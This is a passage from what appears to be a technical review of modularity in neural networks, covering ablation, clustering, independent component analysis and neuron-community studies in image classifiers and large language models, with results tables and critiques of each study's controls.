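With two equal modules, $Q$ can't exceed 0.5. A network at 70% of the maximum could therefore have almost no specialisation.

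The journal version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), uses modules of 25 neurons, enough to solve the task without much spare capacity. It keeps the correlation measure and replaces the other two. For probing, a separate network learns to read a digit from one module's activity. For ablation, a new readout learns to name the digits from both modules, and the experimenters then disable one module. All three measures again showed only weak specialisation once $Q$ passed 0.4, which here means fewer than about 70 of the 625 possible connections between the modules in each direction, and rose sharply only when $Q$ was near its maximum.

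These measures mostly show which digit can be read from a module, and the module may not use that digit. A module that receives a full copy of the other digit counts as unspecialised even if it uses only that digit's parity. The ablation measure is also indirect, because it records damage to the new readout and not to the original task. The experiments therefore show clearly that modular wiring doesn't keep information about the two digits separate, but they are weaker evidence that the modules don't do different jobs.

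When each module had its own output, networks often developed a division of labour in which one module made the decisions and another supplied it with information. The measures did not capture this because the deciding module could predict both digits, so it counted as less specialised.

Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation fell when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one then helps to predict the other. Specialisation rose when resources were scarce. The number of cross-connections mattered most when each module received only its own digit, while module size mattered most when both modules received both digits. In the second case, specialisation appeared once a module was too small to recognise two digits by itself.

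Specialisation also depended on when it was measured. In networks with many cross-connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, and with noisy images it kept dropping afterwards. Two teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same module if they measured it at different steps.

Groups of neurons can also specialise before their connections separate. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised the information shared by two chosen groups of neurons. The groups specialised first, and their connections separated later. Without the penalty, neurons responded to a mixture of the memory task's two channels, even though the channels were independent.

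### Disabling clusters in trained networks

Béna and Goodman decided in advance where the modules were, whereas Hod and colleagues tested clusters that an algorithm had found in ordinary image classifiers. They applied spectral clustering to graphs of weights and of activity, and split each cluster by layer. They then disabled the resulting groups one at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

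They summarised the comparisons in two ways. The Fisher statistic takes each group's percentile $p$ among its random counterparts and averages $-\log p$. It is about 0.98 by chance and higher when unusually many groups do more damage than nearly all random ones. The effect measure describes the typical group:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{2x}{x+\mu}$$

where $x$ is the damage from the group and $\mu$ is the average damage from the random groups. A value of 1 means equal damage, and 1.2 means about 50% more. The team also calculated the effect for the class range, the gap between the image class that lost the most accuracy and the one that lost the least. A group that serves particular classes should have a wide range.

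These are the results for clusters in the weights of whole networks:

| Network and images | Fisher statistic, damage | Effect, damage | Effect, class range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

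All five networks had more highly damaging clusters than expected by chance, but in three of them the typical cluster did less damage than a random group. In every network, the class range, or how much the damage differed between classes, was narrower for clusters than for random groups. It would be wider if each cluster handled certain classes. Lower damage can't be the whole explanation, because in VGG-16 the clusters did more damage than random groups and still spread it more evenly over the classes. The VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 is a partial exception. Its Fisher statistic for class range was 2.12, so a few of its clusters were unusually class-specific even though the typical one wasn't.

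The random groups matched the clusters in size and layer, but not in connection strength. If some clusters contain many units with large weights, disabling them would do more damage than disabling a random group, even if they had no distinct job. Random groups that also matched the clusters in connection strength would be a stricter comparison.

A cluster might also do a job that many classes need, such as detecting curves. To test for this, the team generated an image for each cluster that excited its units as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite a whole cluster, the cluster's units probably respond to related features. Clusters from activity graphs did best on this test, with effects of 1.33 and 1.38 in the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. This is partly expected, because the algorithm grouped these units for having correlated responses. Clusters from weight graphs provide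 more independent evidence, and their effects ranged only from 0.87 to 1.10.

### Communities of co-active neurons

Communities in activity graphs often look meaningful. In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) correlated the activations of all neurons in an image classifier, kept correlations above 0.3, and found communities with the Louvain method. They included the output units as nodes to see which image classes belonged to the same community.

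The graph of a network trained on CIFAR-10 had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, a density of 2.3%. All ten runs of the algorithm found the same three communities. One contained the output units for deer, dog and horse, another those for frog, bird and cat, and the third those for all four kinds of vehicle. A coarser setting merged the two animal communities. Both divisions had a modularity of 0.489, so modularity does not favor either one. A network trained on pictures of clothing grouped tops together, trousers with dresses, and shoes with bags.

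These groupings describe which classes produce similar activity, but they don't show that one set of neurons recognises animals and another recognises vehicles. Horta and colleagues removed neurons, but chose them by centrality, not by community. They suggest the missing test, which is to remove the central neurons of one community and check whether recognition of its classes declines most. An untrained network would be another useful comparison, since photographs of vehicles may produce similar activity even before training because they resemble one another in colour and background. The team also acknowledges that the threshold affects the communities.

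Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, tracked graphs of co-active neurons during training. For each class, they selected the 50 neurons with the highest average activation, then connected neurons that were often highly active on the same images. In most layers, modularity rose with accuracy. The relationship was generally weaker, and sometimes reversed, in networks trained on shuffled labels.

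Part of this structure comes from the method, which selects neurons and counts their joint activity separately for each class. The overlap between classes also stayed large. In the first layer of the digit network, 50 neurons were selected for each digit, and the average number selected for no other digit rose from 11 to 16. On average, more than two thirds of a digit's neurons were therefore still among the most active for at least one other digit, though for one digit the share was only 40%. As with the animal and vehicle communities, nobody disabled a community to see what it did.

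### Similar inputs, different effects

Correlated activity is only one way to define similarity between units. Lange et al. compared eight similarity measures in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Four of the measures are upstream, based on what drives the units. They capture whether two units vary together across images, or whether changes to the same pixels affect both. The other four are downstream, based on how the units affect the output. They capture whether two units push the output in similar directions, or whether one unit's effect on the network's error depends on the other.

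The two approaches can give different results for the same pair of units. For example, two units might be similar upstream because both respond to closed loops, but differ downstream because one raises the score for 8 while the other lowers the score for 1.

In the trained networks, the upstream measures usually agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures. The two families agreed little with each other, even within the same layer of the same network, and training reduced this gap only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in 500 untrained networks, whereas the agreement among upstream measures arose only through training.

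A community in a correlation graph is limited evidence of a distinct job. Correlation is measured between units' activations, upstream of the network's answers, so units in the same community may affect those answers quite differently.

High modularity can also come from duplication. When dropout raised modularity in these networks, the number of clusters barely changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, presumably so that one could replace another that dropout had switched off. Lange et al. suggest that this may also explain why dropout makes weights easier to cluster. A module of near-copies provides backups for one signal, which differs from the usual idea of a module as a part with its own job.

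### Starting from the task

One can also start from a task and look for the part of the network that does it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that keeps or removes each one. They trained the mask to preserve performance on one subtask while removing as many weights as possible. The remaining weights are the module for that subtask.

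Searching for individual weights can separate two jobs that use the same unit through different connections. A graph whose nodes are units would assign both jobs to the same node.

In one experiment, the network had to add or multiply two numbers, and an extra input specified which. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers. The mask for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights as the mask for addition. When a feed-forward network was left with only its addition weights, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

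Another experiment used the same operation twice. The network received four numbers and had to calculate $a+b$ and $c+d$, both modulo 100, using separate inputs and outputs for each sum. After finding the weights needed for one sum, the team removed exactly those weights and tested both sums. The table gives the accuracy for a feed-forward network and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

| Weights removed | LSTM, a+b | LSTM, c+d | Feed-forward, a+b | Feed-forward, c+d |
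|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those needed for a+b | 2% | 100% | 20% | 94% |
| Those needed for c+d | 99% | 2% | 92% | 21% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. The LSTM result is close to a perfect double dissociation, and the search for masks is unlikely to have created it. The search selected which weights to remove but didn't select the remaining ones for any task, yet they still calculated the other sum almost perfectly.

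Yet both modules do addition, which the network learned separately for each pair of inputs. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to use separate weights for different functions but fail to reuse weights for identical ones. Whether two calculations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on the calculations themselves.

The team also found weights in image classifiers whose removal greatly reduced accuracy on a single class. This may be consistent with Hod and colleagues' finding that most clusters were not class-specific, because a class can have its own weights without its own cluster of units if those weights connect units that other classes also use. A method that finds clusters first and then tests them would miss such a module.

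### Are neurons the right nodes?

Modules can also share neurons, as when a rotation turned the two independent channels into a fully connected matrix. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla search for modules of this kind. They multiply a layer's activity $h$ by a matrix $M$ and split the result into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. To disable task A's block, they set it to zero, convert the activity back with the inverse of $M$, and run the rest of the network.

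The comparison covers three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons. A rotation can mix neurons but keeps all lengths and angles. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the activity, up to a limit.

Their double dissociation index is

$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(0,\ \min(s_1,s_2)-\max(c_1,c_2)\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the drop in accuracy on task $i$ when its own block is off, and $c_i$ is the drop on task $i$ when the other task's block is off. The index takes the weaker of the two intended effects and subtracts the larger of the two side effects. A score of zero can therefore mean that ablation does nothing, or that it does plenty of damage in the wrong places.

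One of their experiments shows how this works. Ten recurrent networks learned to watch moving coloured dots, represented by noisy numbers, and to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. The average accuracies with a general linear map were:

| Disabled block | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

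The intended effects are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6. These averages give an index of $0.314-0.036=0.28$. Although the scale ends at 1, accuracy on this task can fall by only about 37 points before it reaches chance, which is 50%, so 0.28 is about three quarters of the practical maximum.

Disabling the remainder hurt both tasks about equally. These networks therefore have separable parts for motion and colour, but they also depend on activity that serves both.

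The experiment also shows why reading information from a network is weaker evidence than ablation. Saha and colleagues found one direction in the activity that predicted the strength of the motion signal well ($R^2=0.77$), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The main comparison uses networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks, such as pointing in the opposite direction from a stimulus or towards the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

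| Network and pair of tasks | Whole neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |

The scores for whole neurons in the first two rows come from ranking neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. In the tanh networks, a learned search for a better assignment of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a random direction would be right 20% of the time, and the practical maximum score is about 0.8.

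The softplus networks separate the two tasks even at the level of neurons. The tanh networks also separate them, but a graph with neurons as nodes would not show it. Finding no neuron communities therefore isn't evidence that a network lacks separate parts.

### How much separation can a learned map create?

A flexible enough map might create the separation it is meant to detect. A rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and a general linear map has 65,536.

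The general map has an advantage because it can skew directions. Suppose task A produces activity in one direction and task B in another, 45 degrees away. Removing all activity along A's direction also shortens B's activity by 29%. A rotation can't avoid this because it keeps the angle at 45 degrees. A general map can treat the two directions as separate axes and remove A's activity while leaving B's intact.

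It could do the same if the directions were only one degree apart, by greatly magnifying the small difference between them. The condition number measures this as the ratio of a map's largest stretch to its smallest. In the two-dimensional example, it is 2.4 when the directions are 45 degrees apart and 115 when they are one degree apart. Some of the maps that Saha and colleagues fitted to a vision model had condition numbers of around 10,000, although the separation also appeared with much less stretching.

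For the recurrent networks, the map learns to put enough information for each task into that task's block, but the test disables a block inside the original network and runs new trials. This is an important safeguard because the network must still perform the other task with its own weights, so relabelling the activity isn't enough to pass.

However, these results are partly selected, because the fitting program regularly checks how strongly each block affects its own task and keeps the version with the largest effects. The index of 0.47 also matches the best result across all the block sizes and stretching limits tested, so a typical setting would score lower.

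Controls help to show how much this freedom matters:

| Test | Index |
|---|---|
| Motion and colour, learned map | 0.261 |
| Motion and colour, random maps with the same stretching | 0.001 |
| Motion and colour, maps learned from shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| Stronger stimulus, with and without a delay | 0.05 (softplus), 0.00 (tanh) |
| Stronger stimulus, with and without a distracting input | 0.05 (softplus), 0.00 (tanh) |

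The random maps are a weak control, since nobody would expect an unfitted map to find the right directions. Shuffled answers are a somewhat better control, but a map fitted to them has no real relationship to learn, so it may miss the task-related activity.

The overlapping tasks in the last two rows are the most convincing control. They use real answers and the same networks, and the table gives their best score over all settings. Each task also has its own cue, so different cues alone can't produce a high index. The method evidently can't separate every pair of tasks, and selection alone is unlikely to explain 0.47.

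The controls do not show whether training created the separation. One could test this with an echo state network, where any separation would have to come from the inputs and the random wiring.

The evidence for larger models is weaker because it doesn't include ablation. The team fitted a map for Swin-Base, a vision transformer, using photographs redrawn in many artistic styles, with one block for content and another for style. On new images, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block had the same style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. With whole neurons, both ratios were close to 1. The same approach separated grammar from meaning in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. It largely failed to separate content from style in the ResNet family, where no general linear map gave a ratio above 1.3.

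Shuffling the content and style labels removed the effect, so the map needs real structure to work. But the map was trained to sort images by content and style, so its success shows only that the model's activity contains both kinds of information in a linearly separable form. Saha and colleagues propose testing whether the model also uses them separately by removing the content block and checking whether object recognition fails while the model can still judge texture.

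## What communities have been found in large language models?

Researchers look for communities in a language model in two ways. Some choose a set of tasks, find the parts of the model that each task relies on, and see which tasks share parts. Others group neurons by their activity alone, then examine what each group does. Published results range from no match with human categories of thought to a nearly clean division into four groups.

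### Weight matrices linked by skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, treated each weight matrix as one node. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has seven of these matrices, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part, which makes 224 nodes in total. They also studied two fine-tuned versions of the model, Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna.

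They built the edges in stages. First, GPT-3.5 read up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and picked the skills each question needs from a list of 53, such as planning, working memory and empathy. The team then pruned the model once for each dataset, removing the weights that mattered least to its questions. A matrix counts as important to a dataset if many of its weights survive and pruning hardly changes the model's accuracy. Combining the two steps gives each matrix $k$ a score $B_{sk}$ for each skill $s$, and the edge between two matrices is

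$$P_{kl}=\sum_{s}B_{sk}B_{sl}$$

The resulting network was very dense, so the team thinned it at random, ran the Louvain method 100 times and merged the results.

They built a second network the same way, with skills as nodes, and compared its communities with four categories from cognitive science: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models at every level of pruning.

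That negative result is clear, but it may reflect the skill tags more than the models. Almost any written question requires comprehension, working memory and reasoning, which belong to three different categories. If GPT-3.5 often assigned them to the same question, its tags linked the categories before any language model was pruned.

The communities of matrices differed significantly in their mix of skills. This difference is partly built into the method, because the edges already measure how similar two matrices' skill scores are. The paper also doesn't compare the communities with those of a randomised network. If each matrix lost the same share of its weights whichever dataset guided the pruning, every edge would have exactly the strength that modularity's null model expects, and no division into communities would have a modularity above zero, but random thinning would still produce some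 communities.

The team used fine-tuning as a causal test. For each community, they chose datasets with a matching mix of skills and trained only that community's matrices on them. They compared this with training an equal number of other matrices, training all the matrices, and no fine-tuning. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Training the matching community changed the weights most but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training other matrices.

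Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills are spread widely through the model. However, each "random" matrix in their test was the same type as the one it replaced and came from only one or two layers away. Neighbouring layers may have similar functions, so the test could miss specialisation that spans a few layers.

### Neurons that serve the same kind of task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at individual feed-forward neurons. They studied six open models, each with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 1.3 to 2.5 million such neurons. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

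Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". The team estimated each neuron's contribution with attribution patching:

$$\text{attribution}_i=\big(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\times\text{gradient}_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation, and the gradient measures how strongly a small change in that activation would shift the model towards the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and also affects the answer. The team kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. In effect, their graph has tasks as nodes, and the weight of each edge is the Jaccard overlap of two tasks' neurons, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

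The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks into four groups without the domain labels gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 against the intended domains.

Two equally large sets of neurons with a Jaccard overlap of 12.9% share about 23% of their members, and two with an overlap of 3.0% share about 6%. Even tasks in the same domain therefore rely mostly on different neurons. But two random sets of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.05%, so tasks in different domains still share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance.

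The team then tested the neurons causally. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the values they would have on the alternative prompt. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on same domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
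| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This large-scale double dissociation is the clearest evidence so far that neurons in large language models specialise by domain. The difference in losses was significant for every domain except social reasoning (p = 0.074). The paper reports an average loss of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. But about two thirds of the within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, and weighting the four domains equally lowers the within-domain average to about 19.

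The size of the losses also depends on the type of ablation. Inserting values from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Setting the neurons to their average activation instead reduced the losses within domains to between 1.8 and 8.0 points in Qwen2.5-32B, still several times larger than the losses across domains. The selected neurons carry domain-specific information, but the model can mostly work without them.

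### Could the prompts explain the domains?

Tasks in the same domain often have similar wording. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Han and colleagues therefore also clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures, based on sentence embeddings, gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the value from clustering by neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after they controlled for this measure, but the effect was much weaker than when they controlled for the other three (a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47).

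Three of the social tasks also start with two solved examples. If the format matters, these three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

As another control, the team analysed GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but fails at reasoning. The language tasks separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning didn't separate from each other, so the prompts alone don't produce the full pattern in every model. But GPT-2 Small has only 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and the top 0.1% is about 37 per task, which is too few to estimate overlap precisely. It also tended to give the same answer to both prompts in a pair, which leaves little for attribution to measure. An early checkpoint of one of the large models would be a better control because it would have the same number of neurons.

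### Dividing all neurons into modules

The domains in that study came from the researchers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, gave their method no labels. They recorded the average activity of every feed-forward neuron in three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) on a varied collection of instructions, and standardised each neuron's values. Their method divides the neurons and the texts at the same time, so that each module $k$ has a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$. It maximises the product of two quantities:

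$$\xi=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|},\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)}$$

The first, $\xi$, is the average activity $A_{ij}$ of neurons on their own module's texts. The second, $B$, is higher when modules are similar in size. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two equal modules give $B=2{,}500$, while splitting both the neurons and the texts 90 to 10 gives only 198. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that raises the product most, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text moves. This resembles the first phase of the Louvain method, except that the researchers set the number of modules $K$ in advance, to 5, 10, 15 or 20.

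In the 7B model with five modules, $\xi$ was 0.445, so neurons were on average almost half a standard deviation more active on their own texts than on texts in general. Chance can't explain a value this high, because the published balance scores imply about 7,000 texts, and with that many, unrelated random activity would give about 0.03.

To test whether the modules were informative, the team summarised each text by how strongly it activated each module and trained a simple classifier to predict the type of text. With 15 modules in the 7B model, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for modules from k-means. The small gap suggests that any reasonable grouping captures much of the information. The paper doesn't include a comparison with random groups of neurons, which would show how much the result depends on grouping at all.

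Yu and colleagues used a language model to name each module from its most typical texts. With 10 modules in the 3B model, one was named "Algorithmic Programming" and another "Writing". With 20 modules, programming had split into modules such as code analysis and system programming, and writing had split into creative, formal and professional writing.

The names describe the texts convincingly, but the study doesn't establish that the model has separate modules. The method assigns every neuron to exactly one module and favours modules of equal size, so it would find modules even if every neuron served several purposes. Yu and colleagues compared their method only with other clustering methods. They didn't compare their results with those from an untrained model, or disable any module to see which abilities the model lost.

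### Networks from independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for analyzing brain scans, can place a neuron in several groups or in none. It starts from a table of activity with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, and assumes that the table is a mixture of a few hidden patterns. Each pattern has a map, which gives every neuron a weight, and a time course, which records how active the pattern is at each token. Many sets of maps can reproduce the same table. For example, if 100 neurons follow one signal and another 100 follow an unrelated signal, the table can be described with a map for each group, or with one map for their sum and another for their difference. ICA finds the first description because it searches for the maps whose weights are distributed least like a bell curve, and mixtures tend to be closer to a bell curve than the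 patterns they combine. Researchers then apply a threshold to each map and call the neurons with the largest weights a functional network.

*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) explains that ordinary ICA searches for independent time courses, while spatial ICA searches for independent maps. Neither uses task labels or builds a graph.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied ICA to the outputs of the feed-forward layers in three models. They extracted 10 template networks from 100 texts, then looked for the same networks in 100 other texts, one text at a time. They did this for news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, and counted a match when two networks shared more than 20% of their combined neurons. GPT-2 had 2,716 matches, Qwen2.5-3B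 had 648, and ChatGLM3-6B had 19, so the evidence for recurring networks is strong in GPT-2 and very weak in ChatGLM3-6B. The team suggests, perhaps rightly, that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that 10 networks are too few to capture them.

Disabling 10 networks in GPT-2, less than 2% of its neurons, lowered its accuracy at classifying news from 86% to 56%, while disabling a random 15% of neurons lowered it only to 85%. The networks clearly contain important neurons, but a fairer control would disable other neurons that are equally active. In the two larger models, most scores fell to zero, far below guessing, so the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers. This suggests general damage rather than the loss of a particular function.

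### Networks as fingerprints

Functional networks may be more useful for tracing where a model came from. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used them to check whether a developer had copied and modified someone else's model. They ran two models on the same 10 Wikipedia passages and used spatial ICA to extract 64 networks from each model. They averaged the activity of each network's neurons at each token and calculated the rank correlation between every network in one model and every network in the other. The score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations, after averaging over the passages.

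| Models compared | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | Fine-tuned | 0.95 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Code Llama | Same base model, 500 billion more tokens | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna | Same base model | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family, different size | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | Unrelated | 0.38 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |
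| Llama-2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.21 |

Direct descendants usually stand out, but the gap between distant relatives and unrelated models is small. Because the score is a maximum, one matching pair of networks is enough to make it high. The score also depends somewhat on the number of networks. With 10 networks instead of 64, the score for the closely related ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 fell from 0.58 to 0.32.

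The networks of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llemma, another of its relatives, scored 0.74 even on random tokens, so the match doesn't depend on meaningful text. The team also measured activity in other models at the neuron positions of Llama-2-7B-chat's networks. The average correlation was 0.60 for Llemma but only 0.005 for OpenLLaMA. Models seem to inherit their networks from a common ancestor, and training the same architecture again from scratch doesn't reproduce them at the same positions.

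### Communities found without labels and tested by ablation

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) combines a label-free search for neuron communities with a causal test. It measures how much each neuron contributes to the model's prediction on each prompt and links neurons that are repeatedly important for the same prompts. Unlike correlations, these links reflect the neurons' effects on the answer. It then finds communities at several resolutions with the Leiden algorithm, a refinement of the Louvain method that prevents disconnected communities.

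The study tests communities on prompts that weren't used to find them. A community is necessary if disabling it substantially changes the model's predictions, and sufficient if the predictions largely survive when it stays on and the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers are off. In one example, six neurons, together with four that are always on, preserved a prediction with all other feed-forward neurons in six layers off. The median KL divergence between the original and new probabilities was 0.053, where zero means they are identical. Communities this small are closer to circuits for single behaviours than to domains such as language or social reasoning.

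### Do the communities resemble those of brains?

Bhandari and colleagues compare their models with three kinds of nervous system. In their account, an octopus's nervous system has nearly independent parts, a human brain has specialised regions with some connections between them, and the brains of birds and small mammals have specialised parts that depend heavily on one another. They place language models closest to birds and small mammals because the matrices had edges to many communities and training all the matrices worked best.

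No animal's network was measured, and neither reason is specific to birds. In a dense graph, every node has edges to many communities. Training all the matrices adjusts far more weights than training one community, so it could easily perform better even in a strongly specialised network.

Han and colleagues claim more specifically that language models develop "the same modular organization" as the human brain. They argue that if evolution and training on text both produce this organisation, it may be a general property of intelligent systems. This organisation also can't depend on saving energy, one proposed reason for specialisation in brains, because training doesn't penalise a model for using more neurons.

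Their four domains correspond to brain networks that neuroscientists have identified in people. But the study involved no brain scans, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a scanner. The domains also match ordinary intuition about which tasks are alike, so finding them in the models isn't much evidence of a specifically human organisation. A better test would use tasks that the brain groups in an unexpected way. Computer code is the nearest example in the study. It looks like language, but people process it mostly with the network they use for logic and arithmetic, and the models also grouped it with logic and arithmetic.

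The analogy with evolution is also limited because bats and birds evolved wings independently, while language models learn from text written by people, who may already keep these subjects apart.

In their fingerprint study, Liu and colleagues treat separately trained model families as different "neural species" with their own patterns of activity. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that the same tasks share neurons in all six of their models. Two models could both use separate neurons for arithmetic and grammar and still have networks whose activity rises and falls at different times.

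### Does the method or the model explain the disagreement?

| Study | Nodes | What groups them | Labels | Comparison | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | Similar skill scores | Skill tags from GPT-3.5 | None for the communities | Fine-tuning one community |
| Han and colleagues | Tasks | Shared top neurons | Chosen tasks, but no domain labels in the clustering | Shuffled domain labels, prompt similarity, GPT-2 | Replacing activations |
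| Yu and colleagues | Neurons and texts | High activity | None | Other clustering methods | None |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Feed-forward outputs | Same ICA map | None | Random neurons | Disabling networks |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Coordinates of a layer's output | Same ICA map | None | Unrelated models | None |
| *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* | Neurons | Importance for the same prompts | None | Prompts not used in the search | Disabling and isolating communities |

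The sharpest disagreement is between Bhandari and colleagues, whose communities didn't match cognitive categories, and Han and colleagues, whose clusters mostly did. Llama-2-7B is older and much smaller than the other six models, but the difference in node size could explain the disagreement by itself. The neurons for the four domains are largely in the same middle and late layers. A feed-forward matrix in Llama-2-7B has weights for 11,008 neurons. If a domain relies on only 0.1% of them, or about 11, it would have a tiny effect on the share of surviving weights in the whole matrix.

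The cut-off for selecting neurons also affects the result, even with the same models and tasks. When Han and colleagues kept the top 0.05% of neurons, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. With the top 5%, the ratio was only 1.4. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but subtracting the chance overlap raises the second ratio only to about 1.5, so the additional neurons are less specialised. The choice of model changed the ratio less than the choice of cut-off did. At the usual cut-off, the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 5.9 across the six large models and didn't rise steadily with size.

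A third study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), compared the circuits for 10 tasks in five models. It found little overlap between tasks that test the form of language, such as grammar, and tasks that use language for something else, such as reasoning. It also found little overlap among the grammar-like tasks themselves, and so no single language network. The apparent conflict with Han and colleagues is partly a matter of emphasis. Their language tasks had an overlap of 9.9%, which means that they shared only about 18% of their neurons. That overlap is small, but it is ten times the overlap with other domains. Both studies found a clearer separation when they tested whether the parts for one task mattered for another.

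Differences between models may still matter, since GPT-2 didn't separate the kinds of reasoning. Running the neuron-level analysis on Llama-2-7B, the model in which the skill communities didn't match, would help to settle the question because it would change the method but not the model.

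## Do models have hubs, and do they depend on them?

The answer depends on what counts as a hub. A node with many edges in a wiring graph has many direct connections, whereas a node in a correlation graph may have many edges only because it belongs to a large community whose members all correlate with one another.

Suppose a correlation graph has one community of 100 nodes and two of 20, and every node is connected to all the others in its community. One node in a small community also has ten edges to each of the other two communities. It has 39 edges in total and a participation coefficient of 0.63, and it is the only node that connects all three communities. Ranking by degree places it below all 100 nodes in the large community, which have at least 99 edges each.

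Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks*, argue that brain researchers may have made this mistake. Earlier studies ranked regions by degree and identified parts of the default mode system, a large set of regions active at rest, as hubs. Power and colleagues instead looked for regions that take part in several subnetworks and for places where several systems lie close together. Both methods identified the same set of regions, which differs from the earlier hubs.

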